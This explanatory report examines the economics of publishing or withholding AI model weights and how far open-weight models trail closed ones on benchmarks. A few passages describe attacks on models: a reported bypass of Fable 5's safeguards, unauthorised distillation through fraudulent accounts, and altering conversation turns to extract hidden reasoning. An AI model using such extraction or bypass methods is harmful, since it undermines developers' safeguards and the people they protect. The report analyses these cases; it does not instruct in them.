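# Whether restricting copies of AI model weights makes models less useful and less competitive

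## What restricting copies of a model means

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is stored as a file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until it produces the desired outputs. The weights then hold most of what the model has learned. Some developers publish the file so that anyone can download it, as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have done with many of their models. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI with their strongest models, keep the file private and sell access over the internet. People disagree about whether keeping the weights private makes a model less useful to customers. They also disagree about whether it causes the developer to lose ground to rivals who give their models away, or helps it keep a lead because nobody can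 copy its model.

### Weights and what a copy allows

Nearly all the expense of a model comes from developing it rather than copying it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copying one only requires downloading its weights. In July 2026, Moonshot released the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model. Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive.

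Running the copy costs more. The model's technical description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion weights as active at each step, but all 2.8 trillion must be quickly accessible, which in practice means owning or renting a server full of specialised chips. Small models run on much less hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model fits on the phone.

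Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model without involving its maker or sending the maker any data. *AI Model Weights*, part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, names health care and finance as industries where this matters. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data for a particular task, such as drafting legal documents or handling a language the developer neglected. Some developers withhold a model's weights but sell fine-tuning as a service, in which case they decide what kinds of changes to allow.

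A company that has a copy of a model can also sell access to it. Such a company, called a host, runs the model on its own machines and charges for the answers. When Willison wrote about Kimi K3 on July 27, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, was already offering it from seven providers.

Finally, the holder of a copy can keep using the model after its maker withdraws it. On June 12, 2026, the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believed that the order stemmed from a reported way around Fable's safeguards. The company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive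 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), hundreds of millions of people had access to the recalled model. Fable 5 was back by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Nobody could have switched off a downloaded copy this way, but for the same reason, a developer that finds a flaw in a published model cannot make the holders of copies install the fix.

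An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, sometimes under licence conditions. The developer of a closed model withholds the weights, so customers can use the model only through the developer or its chosen partners. They usually do so through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model that someone else runs. "Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight". The standard definition of open-source AI requires an account of the training data, and Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined met this requirement.

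Access also varies more than the two categories suggest. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels, from models that no outsider can use to models published with everything needed to rebuild them. A model can also move between levels. Moonshot sold a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its API when it had not yet released the weights.

### Three ways of copying

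The simplest way to get a copy is to download weights that the developer has published under a licence, which sets out what people may do with them.

Theft means taking the same file without permission. RAND, an American research organisation, describes weights as the crown jewels of a developer's work, because a thief gets the product of all the spending on data, algorithms and computing power and can use it directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Weights can also leak, and NTIA's sources include a March 2023 news report that Meta's language model had leaked online.

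Distillation does not require access to the model's weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The resulting model has different weights but some of the same abilities. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, so the method is not illicit in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission through more than 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account.

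Someone who distills a model, by training another model on its answers, gets less than someone who steals its weights. They must still pay for a training run, and their model learns only what the answers reveal. But distillation is much harder to prevent, because the answers are what a closed developer sells.

### The ladder of restrictions

Developers can restrict copying by several means, which the table sets out roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

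| Restriction | What the developer does | Way of copying it works against |
|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | Publishes the weights but limits their use or resale | Licensed download, by narrowing what the copy is good for |
| Withheld weights | Offers no download and sells access through an API | Licensed download |
| Blocked countries or customers | Refuses service to certain places or firms | Distillation |
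| Reduced detail in answers | Hides the model's reasoning or other parts of its output | Distillation |
| Limited release | Offers the model only to selected customers | Distillation |
| Few guarded sites | Keeps the weight files in a small number of secured data centres | Theft |

A developer can combine these restrictions. Anthropic withholds its weights, bars use of its services in China, encrypts its models' reasoning, and at first released Mythos only to selected partners. Not all of these restrictions exist only to prevent copying. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" for the ban in China, and eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* attributes the limited release of Mythos to its cybersecurity capabilities. Both measures still make distillation harder and change who can use the model.

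Licence conditions are the weakest form of restriction because they work only if whoever holds a copy obeys them or a court enforces them. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) sorted the usual conditions into payments or agreements required above a revenue threshold, branding requirements and limits on use, and noted that courts have not tested many of them.

Reduced detail mostly concerns reasoning. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps make good training material for a rival. They are also of interest to honest customers. The programmer Armin Ronacher has complained that closed models usually hide their reasoning, whereas open-weight models reveal it. There can be a direct charge too. Distillers often alter the earlier turns of a conversation to get at a model's reasoning, and some ordinary software alters them for reasons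 of its own. Anthropic offers customers with such software a stopgap, under which the request goes through but the model no longer sees the affected reasoning. It warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens. (A token is the unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, by which developers count and price use.)

Guarding the sites that hold the weights requires ordinary security on an unusual scale. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises a study by Irregular and RAND. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weight files and defined five levels of protection, against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. A developer that tries to meet the higher levels may have to keep its model out of data centres where customers would like to run it.

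Governments can impose most of these levels of restriction on developers. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists bans on publishing weights, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, limits on APIs, and compulsory staged release, in which access widens step by step. One drawback it lists is that investment and talent could move to more permissive countries.

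### Usefulness and competitiveness

A model's usefulness is what customers can do with it and how well. This includes the quality of its answers, whether a bank may use it on confidential records, whether a firm can adapt it, and whether it will still be available next month.

Competitiveness is the developer's standing against its rivals, measured by token share, revenue share, price, and capability relative to rival models. Token share is a model's fraction of all the text that models process, and revenue share is its fraction of all the money customers pay for them. The two can differ widely. If one developer sells 20 million tokens at $5 per million and another sells 80 million at $1 per million, the first has a fifth of the tokens and 56% of the revenue.

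Relative capability is often expressed as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. A lot of money depends on such numbers. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations that depend on the best AI staying scarce and lucrative.

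A restriction can lower usefulness and raise competitiveness at once. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), an economics paper, states the condition under which training a model pays:

(price − running cost) × lifetime usage ≥ training cost

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model costs $500 million to train and $2 per million tokens to run, and that the developer charges $10 per million tokens. If the developer withholds the weights, it earns $8 per million tokens and recovers the training cost after 62.5 trillion tokens. If it publishes them, a host that paid nothing for training can make a profit charging $3. If the developer has to match that price, its margin falls to $1 and it needs 500 trillion tokens to recover the training cost, eight times as many. A hospital that may not send patient notes to outside computers cannot use the model at all if the weights are withheld, but the developer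 is still better off withholding them.

Prices do not always fall that far. Most providers selling Kimi K3 in July 2026 charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, though Moonshot's licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with it before selling the model.

Restricting copies can also make a developer less competitive. In the economic model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), published model information and reusable software make a later model family easier for outside companies to evaluate and adapt. A developer that withholds its weights loses some of this benefit, and may end up with less useful models and fewer customers. Theory alone does not settle whether this loss is larger than the competitive benefit of restricting copies.

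### Why the effect is hard to isolate

For a clean test, a developer would release one finished model's weights to randomly chosen customers, withhold them from the rest, and compare the two groups. No developer has done this, and it is hard to see how one could, because released weights soon spread to everyone and nobody can recall them.

The available evidence compares different models from different companies, which chose their policies for reasons connected with the outcome. Closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, so their large revenue share may reflect their quality and have little to do with secrecy. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which affects who will buy them regardless of their licences. A model that starts closed and then opens offers the closest to a fair comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so, but Willison was already calling it a "soon-to-be"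 open-weight model while Moonshot was selling it only through the API, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Buyers who knew a download was coming may have behaved differently from buyers who expected none.

Each kind of study measures only part of the effect. An economic model can vary openness while holding everything else fixed, but its results depend on its assumptions. Capability scores show how far apart two AI models are, but not why. Market records count use through APIs and marketplaces but miss the copies that firms run privately, where much of the benefit of downloading should appear. Surveys record only the reasons people give for their choices. A laboratory experiment can switch a single restriction on and off for one model and a handful of tasks, but it can't measure how the market responds. Reports of copying come largely from the companies that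 say rivals copied them, and a company usually has several motives for opening or closing a model.

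## Economic models of releasing or withholding weights

Suppose a developer sells 100 units of use of its AI model at $6 each, and each unit costs $1 to run. Its profit is $500. If it publishes the weights, other companies can host the model, and competition pushes the price towards $1, which removes most of that profit. Releasing the weights is then profitable only if wider use of the model earns the developer more elsewhere than it loses here.

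The amount the developer needs to make per unit elsewhere in its business depends on how much use grows. It needs about $1.67 if the lower price triples use to 300 units, but $4.17 if use grows only to 120 units.

A developer that releases its weights could benefit financially in several ways. A company with a cloud business can charge for running the model on its machines. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* gives the example of Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and also sells access to them through its cloud service. Outsiders may improve the model at no cost to its developer, and a company that earns its money from advertising can build the improved model into its own apps. A maker of phones or chips may sell more of them. A well-regarded release can make hiring easier. A free model can also take income away from a rival that the developer competes with in other markets.

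Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, summarise two papers on side income from AI models. Leisten (2025) concludes that releasing weights can pay when a related service, such as hosting, is profitable enough and outside applications increase demand for it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) argue that AI developers struggle to keep the gains from their advances to themselves, so they depend more on the other assets needed to bring a product to market.

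The $500 that release has to bring in also depends on competition. If somebody else has already published a model that is nearly as good, customers will not pay $6 for the closed one. A developer that can charge only $2 earns $100 by keeping its model closed, so release has to bring in only $100 to match that.

### The size of the developer's lead

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) formalizes this last point. In its analysis, a technology company owns a model that is better than the best open one. The company also owns some of the applications that could use the model, and other companies own the rest. If the company withholds its model, it can charge the others a fee, but only its own use improves the model. If it releases the model, it loses the fees, but everybody's use improves the model and the company's own applications become more profitable.

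Habibi proves that if releasing and withholding a model are worth the same to a company at some size of lead, the company should release when its lead is smaller than that and withhold when it is larger. Outside companies pay only for the difference in quality, so a developer with a small lead gives up little by releasing. In this analysis, withholding also has the advantage that the company can still release the model next year, while a release is final.

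The company's share of applications also affects its decision. In Habibi's simulations, companies with a middling share are the most inclined to release. A company with few applications gains little from outside improvements and prefers to collect fees, while one that owns nearly all of them makes most of the improvements itself. Habibi argues that even the largest technology companies have only a middling share for language models, because the models have so many uses. IBM filed the most US patent applications on text generation in Habibi's data, but its filings fell in only about a quarter of the technical fields found across all such filings.

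Data on 86 models fit the prediction about leads. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model's weights for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on MMLU, a broad test of language understanding scored out of 100. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to release weights than other for-profit developers with comparable models. These are correlations, and fear of misuse would produce much the same pattern because it also grows with a model's abilities.

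Habibi also looked for the outside improvements that are supposed to reward companies for releasing weights. In February 2023, Meta made the weights of its LLaMA model available to researchers. Habibi compared about 6,400 people who had worked on language-model code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with about 4,800 programmers outside AI. After the release, the language-model group's activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the comparison group, depending on the method and the period. The group's activity was already rising somewhat before the release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after it, but a smaller increase remains if the analysis stops the day before GPT-4 appeared. Contributions to public code clearly rose only among academics. It is therefore plausible that release stimulates outside work, but the data do not cover how much of that work Meta could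 use.

### Keeping a customer who could switch

Fees and outside improvements are not the only things at stake. A developer's published material may also help its customers move to a rival, and this is the danger at the centre of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. The analysis involves an established developer, a newcomer whose model arrives later, and a deployer, meaning a company that builds an application on somebody else's model. The two AI models are equally capable, so only fees and the cost of adapting them decide between them. Events run in this order:

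1. The established developer chooses a high or a low fee per unit of use. It also chooses how open to be. Openness here covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, or anything else that makes a model cheaper to adapt.
2. The deployer decides how much to invest in adapting the model. A lower fee and greater openness both lead it to invest more, and a better application attracts more use.
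3. Through that use, the deployer learns how this family of models behaves. Adapting the next model in the family becomes cheaper.
4. The newcomer offers its model at the low fee. Whatever the established developer published earlier makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt as well, because the deployer can reuse the published tools and configurations.
5. The deployer chooses the model that now earns it more.

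By this stage the established developer also charges the low fee, and the deployer stays with it if

strength of learning × first-period use ≥ first-period openness

Openness affects both sides of this condition. It increases first-period use, which gives the deployer more experience with the established developer's models, but it also makes it easier for the deployer to leave. A low fee increases use without making it easier to leave.

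The developer has three sensible strategies, which the paper calls Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table shows results from the paper's formulas for one of its illustrative settings, in arbitrary units.

| | Weak learning (0.10) | Moderate learning (0.20) | Strong learning (0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness (maximum 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
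| First-period use | 3.1 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Second-period use | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Whose model the deployer uses in the second period | Newcomer's | Established developer's | Established developer's |
| Established developer's total profit | 7.8 | 7.9 | 9.5 |

When learning is weak, the developer cannot keep the customer at a reasonable cost, so it opens fully, charges the high fee while it can and lets the customer go. When learning is moderate, it keeps the high fee and restricts openness just enough to prevent a switch. When learning is strong, it cuts the fee, which builds enough experience for it to be fairly open again. Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger, though some settings rule out one or more of these strategies.

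If the developer in the Defend column had opened its model fully, use would have matched the Harvest column, at 3.1 in the first period and 14.1 in the second. Restricting openness cuts use by almost half in both periods and raises the developer's profit by about 1%.

Forcing the developer to open fully raises total welfare in the Defend case but can lower it in the Dominate case. The paper defines total welfare as all the companies' profits plus the benefit to users. Under full openness, the developer cannot keep the customer, so it no longer has a reason to charge a low fee. With learning at 0.26, the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and first-period use drops from 5.4 to 3.1. Second-period use rises slightly, but total welfare falls by about 3%. The paper calls this an openness trap. At these settings, the trap exists only when learning is between about 0.257 and 0.267, at the top of the range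 that the analysis allows. With learning at 0.25, the same rule raises welfare. The trap can also disappear if part of the deployer's experience carries over to the newcomer's model.

In the paper's model, a merger between the developer and the deployer removes the fee between them and leads to full openness, but it ties the deployer to one developer's models. With learning at 0.10, a merger doubles first-period use to 6.3. Second-period use falls from 14.1 to 10.2 because the deployer can no longer switch to the newcomer's better-supported model. With learning at 0.26, use rises in both periods.

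A small government subsidy for using AI can benefit everyone, leaving aside its cost to the government, if it moves the developer from Defend to Harvest. If it moves the developer from Dominate to Defend, the developer becomes less open and raises its fee by more than the subsidy. In the paper's example of a 0.5 subsidy, the fee rises from 0.8 to 2.5 per unit, so the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8.

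This analysis assumes that the established developer is the only seller of its own model. Under Harvest, the developer opens its model fully and still collects its high fee, whereas in the example at the start of this section, rival hosts would have taken that fee away. The analysis is therefore a better fit for a developer that shares tools and documentation but controls access than for one that publishes weights under a permissive licence. It also leaves out the capability lead that drives Habibi's result.

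### Opening a model to attract specialists

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the bargain between a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model to one field, such as law. It does not include rival developers. A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source and sets a penalty for models that fall short. The developer and the specialist then bargain over how to divide the revenue. Next, the developer chooses an openness level between 0 and 1, and the specialist decides whether to take part and, if so, how much to improve the model.

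A developer with a closed model receives its agreed share of the revenue and pays the running costs. As it opens the model, it exchanges this share for a usually smaller gain in reputation and takes on the work of documenting and releasing the model, but it passes running costs to the specialist. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply. The amount by which it chooses to improve performance is

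openness × (1 − developer's share × (1 − openness) − running cost × openness) ÷ 2

With an openness of 0.5, a developer's share of one half and a running cost of 0.01, the specialist adds about 0.19 to the model's performance, regardless of where the model started. That nearly triples the performance of a weak model that starts at 0.1, but improves a strong one that starts at 1 by only about a fifth, and the strong model's developer would have to give up much more revenue to get that improvement. Strong models therefore tend to stay closed in the game, while the developer of a weak one may open it partway.

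In one of the paper's examples, the model starts at 0.1 and stays closed, even though partial openness would leave both companies better off. The developer expects too little from the result to justify the cost of opening. A penalty for staying closed can fix this, partly because it changes the bargain to give the developer a larger share of the revenue. When the model starts at 1, a stricter definition of open source can still lead to more openness and a better final product, but the specialist gains at the developer's expense.

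A regulator can also require too much openness. If the penalty is small compared with what openness would cost, the developer pays it and keeps the model closed, and both companies are worse off. The penalty needed to make the developer comply rises with the required level of openness and with how good the model already is. If both the requirement and the penalty are very high, the developer withdraws from the market.

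These results come from specific cost formulas, and Qiu and colleagues had to find the bargaining outcomes numerically. Their game has only one developer, so they can show how partial release helps a model gain users but not how it affects the developer's standing against a rival.

### An estimate from Hugging Face data

In each of these analyses, release is justified if its later benefits are assumed to be large enough. Jamison and Yu tried to measure these benefits. They used data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, on 95 models owned by Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They counted how many outside developers built on each model each month from July 2023 to October 2025. They also scored each model's openness on its weights, licence, training data, architecture, and how easily others could fine-tune and run it.

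Jamison and Yu found that more open models attracted more developers, but the effect shrank as quality rose. They estimate that it reaches zero at a quality of about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best model in the data scored 0.575. They suggest that openness is worth less for strong models because most people can't run such large models themselves. They also found that having 100 more developers building on a model was associated with a quality score about 0.05 higher for its successor. This would be a large improvement, since the median score was only 0.17, but the estimate rests on 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak.

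To get from here to motives, Jamison and Yu assumed that every owner chooses the degree of openness that suits it best. At that point, a little more openness must bring in exactly as much as it costs:

cost of a little more openness = short-term benefit + long-term benefit

They estimated that the short-term benefit of releasing weights covers less than half of the cost. In their account, later benefits cover the rest. Outside developers produce data, fixes and feedback, the owner uses them to build a better model, and the better model attracts more developers. In separate estimates for four owners, only Qwen's short-term benefit was clearly above zero.

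Nobody observes what openness costs. Jamison and Yu first assumed that each additional adopter is worth 2.5 units to the owner in the short term, and looked for the costs that would best explain owners' choices if owners cared only about the present. Holding those costs fixed, they then estimated the value of an adopter and got 0.03, about one eightieth of what they had assumed. One could repeat the procedure with each new estimate until the assumed and estimated values agree, but they report that this is unstable with their data.

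In Jamison and Yu's checks, the main cost parameter depends heavily on the starting value. It is 105 in the standard version, which starts from 2.5, but 211 when the starting value is 5 and 0.0016 when it is 1. They report that the long-term benefit remains larger than the short-term one in every version. But they acknowledge that the two terms are nearly scaled copies of each other, which makes it difficult to tell how much each contributes. The long-term figure could also include other motives, such as prestige or a wish to weaken a closed rival.

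A more basic limit is that all 95 models have published weights, so the data only compare more open releases with less open ones. The study makes it plausible that developers who publish their weights don't do so mainly for immediate income, but it does not measure what a closed developer would gain or lose by publishing its weights.

### Pricing against a cheap open rival

A developer that withholds its weights still has to respond when others publish theirs. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out how a closed seller should set prices when hosts offer an open model at the cost of running it. The seller cannot tell how much each customer values its model, so it offers several plans with different token budgets and lets customers choose.

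The seller should not compete for the customers who would gain the least from its model. These customers use only the open model, and the seller could not match that model's price at a profit.

Mid-range customers need the most attention because they are tempted to buy a small plan for their important work and do the rest on the open model. The seller should give them a token budget just large enough that topping it up elsewhere is no longer worthwhile. To use invented figures, a seller that used to charge them $100 for 10 million tokens might now offer 15 million for $120, which lowers the price per million from $10 to $8. In *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview published by the Toulouse School of Economics, Smolin summarizes the advice as lowering prices for mid-range users.

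Customers who value the model most stay with the closed seller and buy as many tokens as they would if the open model did not exist. They may pay less, though, because the middle plan has become a better deal and the seller must keep the top plan attractive by comparison.

Bergemann and colleagues prove this result for an open model that gains nothing from fine-tuning. This assumption favors the closed seller, because fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to want a copy of the weights. A bank or hospital with valuable data of its own might switch to the open model even if it is a high-value customer. The analysis also takes the quality of both models as given, so it does not address whether lower income would leave the closed developer with less to spend on its next model.

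Habibi gives a different reason for lower prices. Customers who leave for the open model help improve it, which makes it a stronger rival later. A closed seller should therefore charge less than the price that would earn it the most today.

An open model can also hold prices down without winning many customers. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored the prices of Chinese APIs since early 2025, even for customers who never switched to it. But prices have not converged. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* found open models to be 90% cheaper than closed models of the same intelligence, and *State of AI* (2026) describes closed models as keeping the high-value tasks. This is roughly how the theory predicts customers will divide.

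### When each choice pays

A developer has several options between full release and withholding. For example, it can publish the weights but charge hosts that sell the model. If the developer in the opening example charges hosts $2 per unit, the price settles near $3. If hosts sell 200 units at that price, the developer receives $400 and needs only $100 from elsewhere.

A developer can also publish a weaker model and keep its best one closed. By Habibi's reasoning, this costs the developer little if other open models are already as good as the weaker one. Otherwise, the release narrows the quality gap that customers are paying for.

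The table sets out the conditions that matter most in these analyses and how far outsiders can check them.

| Condition | Choice it favours | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has a large lead over the best open model | Withholding | Test scores show the lead, though not what it is worth to customers |
| Many hosts could sell the model at close to running cost | Withholding, or a licence that charges hosts | Hosts publish their prices, but their costs are mostly private |
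| The developer has other products that earn more when the model spreads | Release | Company accounts show the size of these businesses, but rarely what a model adds to them |
| Outsiders' improvements find their way into the developer's next model | Release | Anyone can count published adaptations, but only the developer knows which ones it used |
| The model is too weak to sell well without a specialist's work | Partial release | Test scores and published adaptations give a rough idea |
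| Customers' experience with a model makes them moderately reluctant to leave | Partial release | Nobody has measured this directly |

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites a Hugging Face report from August 2026 that counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. The count shows that many people build on Qwen, but it doesn't measure the value of their adaptations, from which Alibaba may have learned a great deal or almost nothing.

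Customers' experience would be easier to measure. The same paper proposes giving teams different amounts of practice with one developer's model, then setting them new tasks, some with that model and some with a rival's. If practice makes only the familiar model easier to adapt, customers have a reason to stay with its developer. The developer gains no such advantage if practice helps equally with both models, and it then loses its reason for the Defend strategy.

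## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Habibi's prediction depends on the size of a developer's lead, which researchers usually measure as a lag. Raschka counts back from the day a developer published a model's weights to the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale.

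| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

These lags range from about two months to six and show no steady trend. A lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so figures from release day show the lag at its smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by December 3.

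We can't tell from past lags when open-weight models will reach today's top score. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) forecast in July that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its limited release. That forecast was probably too pessimistic, because Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index by November, and scaling01 estimated that even the earlier Fable 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview.

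### Averages and what they rest on

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

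Epoch used a lenient test for catching up. It recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the results, and an open-weight model passed if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. On its Epoch Capabilities Index, the average gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

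Mozilla arrived at 4.4 months from a different kind of data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on two-hour tasks. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models should at any moment handle tasks longer by a factor of

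2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. An open-weight model 4.4 months behind it would have a horizon of about 7 hours.

METR has tested few open-weight models, so the agreement with Epoch is weaker evidence than it seems. METR's log of updates up to May 2026 lists no open-weight models after Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, and the forum user louismegatron found no Chinese models in the newer version of the data, which Mozilla cites. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months. If the trends for open-weight and closed models both continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but so few measurements give little support for that projection.

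The estimated gap can depend more on the index than on the averaging method. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. A preliminary calculation on Epoch's index put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. Epoch's method accounts for how hard each test is and how well it separates models. It also draws on advanced mathematics problems, where Kimi K3 trailed an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

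Extrapolating from a single favourable index is even riskier. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), half in jest, extended the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in a straight line and projected that it would reach zero on December 3, 2026. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using a related index.

### Where the gap is narrow and where it is wide

Kimi K3 entered the evaluator Arena's front-end coding test in first place, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In that test, developers vote on websites without knowing which model built them. Mozilla lists Kimi K3 at 88.3 and Sol at 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. The gap is wider on FrontierSWE, which uses real software-engineering problems, with Kimi K3 at 81.2 and Fable 5 at 86.6.

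In professional work, closed models keep a clearer lead. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 is 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of tasks from expert occupations. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−92 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.63

Fable 5 should therefore produce the better work in about 63 of 100 head-to-head comparisons. A customer might not notice the difference on a single task, but a law firm with thousands of tasks probably would.

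The gap is larger on long documents. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Mozilla lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 41%. DeepSeek V4 Pro is older than Kimi K3, so this comparison may overstate the current gap. Mozilla also says that vendors, who have a commercial interest in the results, ran most of the tests behind its comparison of Kimi K3 with closed models.

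Independent testers have found that the measured gap depends on who picks the tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model was about two months behind the leading US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's own benchmarks. The table gives the share of tasks solved on five of CAISI's nine benchmarks.

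| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Public software-engineering test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Unpublished software-engineering test (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

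CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before it had results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. The most telling result is that DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software-engineering test, which any developer can study, but by 34 points on the private one.

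Open-weight models also lag by more than the average in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, the strongest models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar gap for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. UK AISI, Britain's AI security institute, estimated that the earlier GLM-5.2 trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for previous models.

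Customers may not get the full benefit of the closed models' lead, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off those models' safeguards for the tests, whereas the versions on sale refuse some hacking requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

louismegatron suggests a way for customers to make up for a weaker model, which is to run it more than once. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

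1 − (1 − p)^n

A second attempt raises a 50% chance of success to 75% if the attempts are independent, but METR's data suggest that they are not. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it has even odds on the rest, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to only 58%. The customer must also be able to tell which attempt worked.

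### Disputes over the benchmarks

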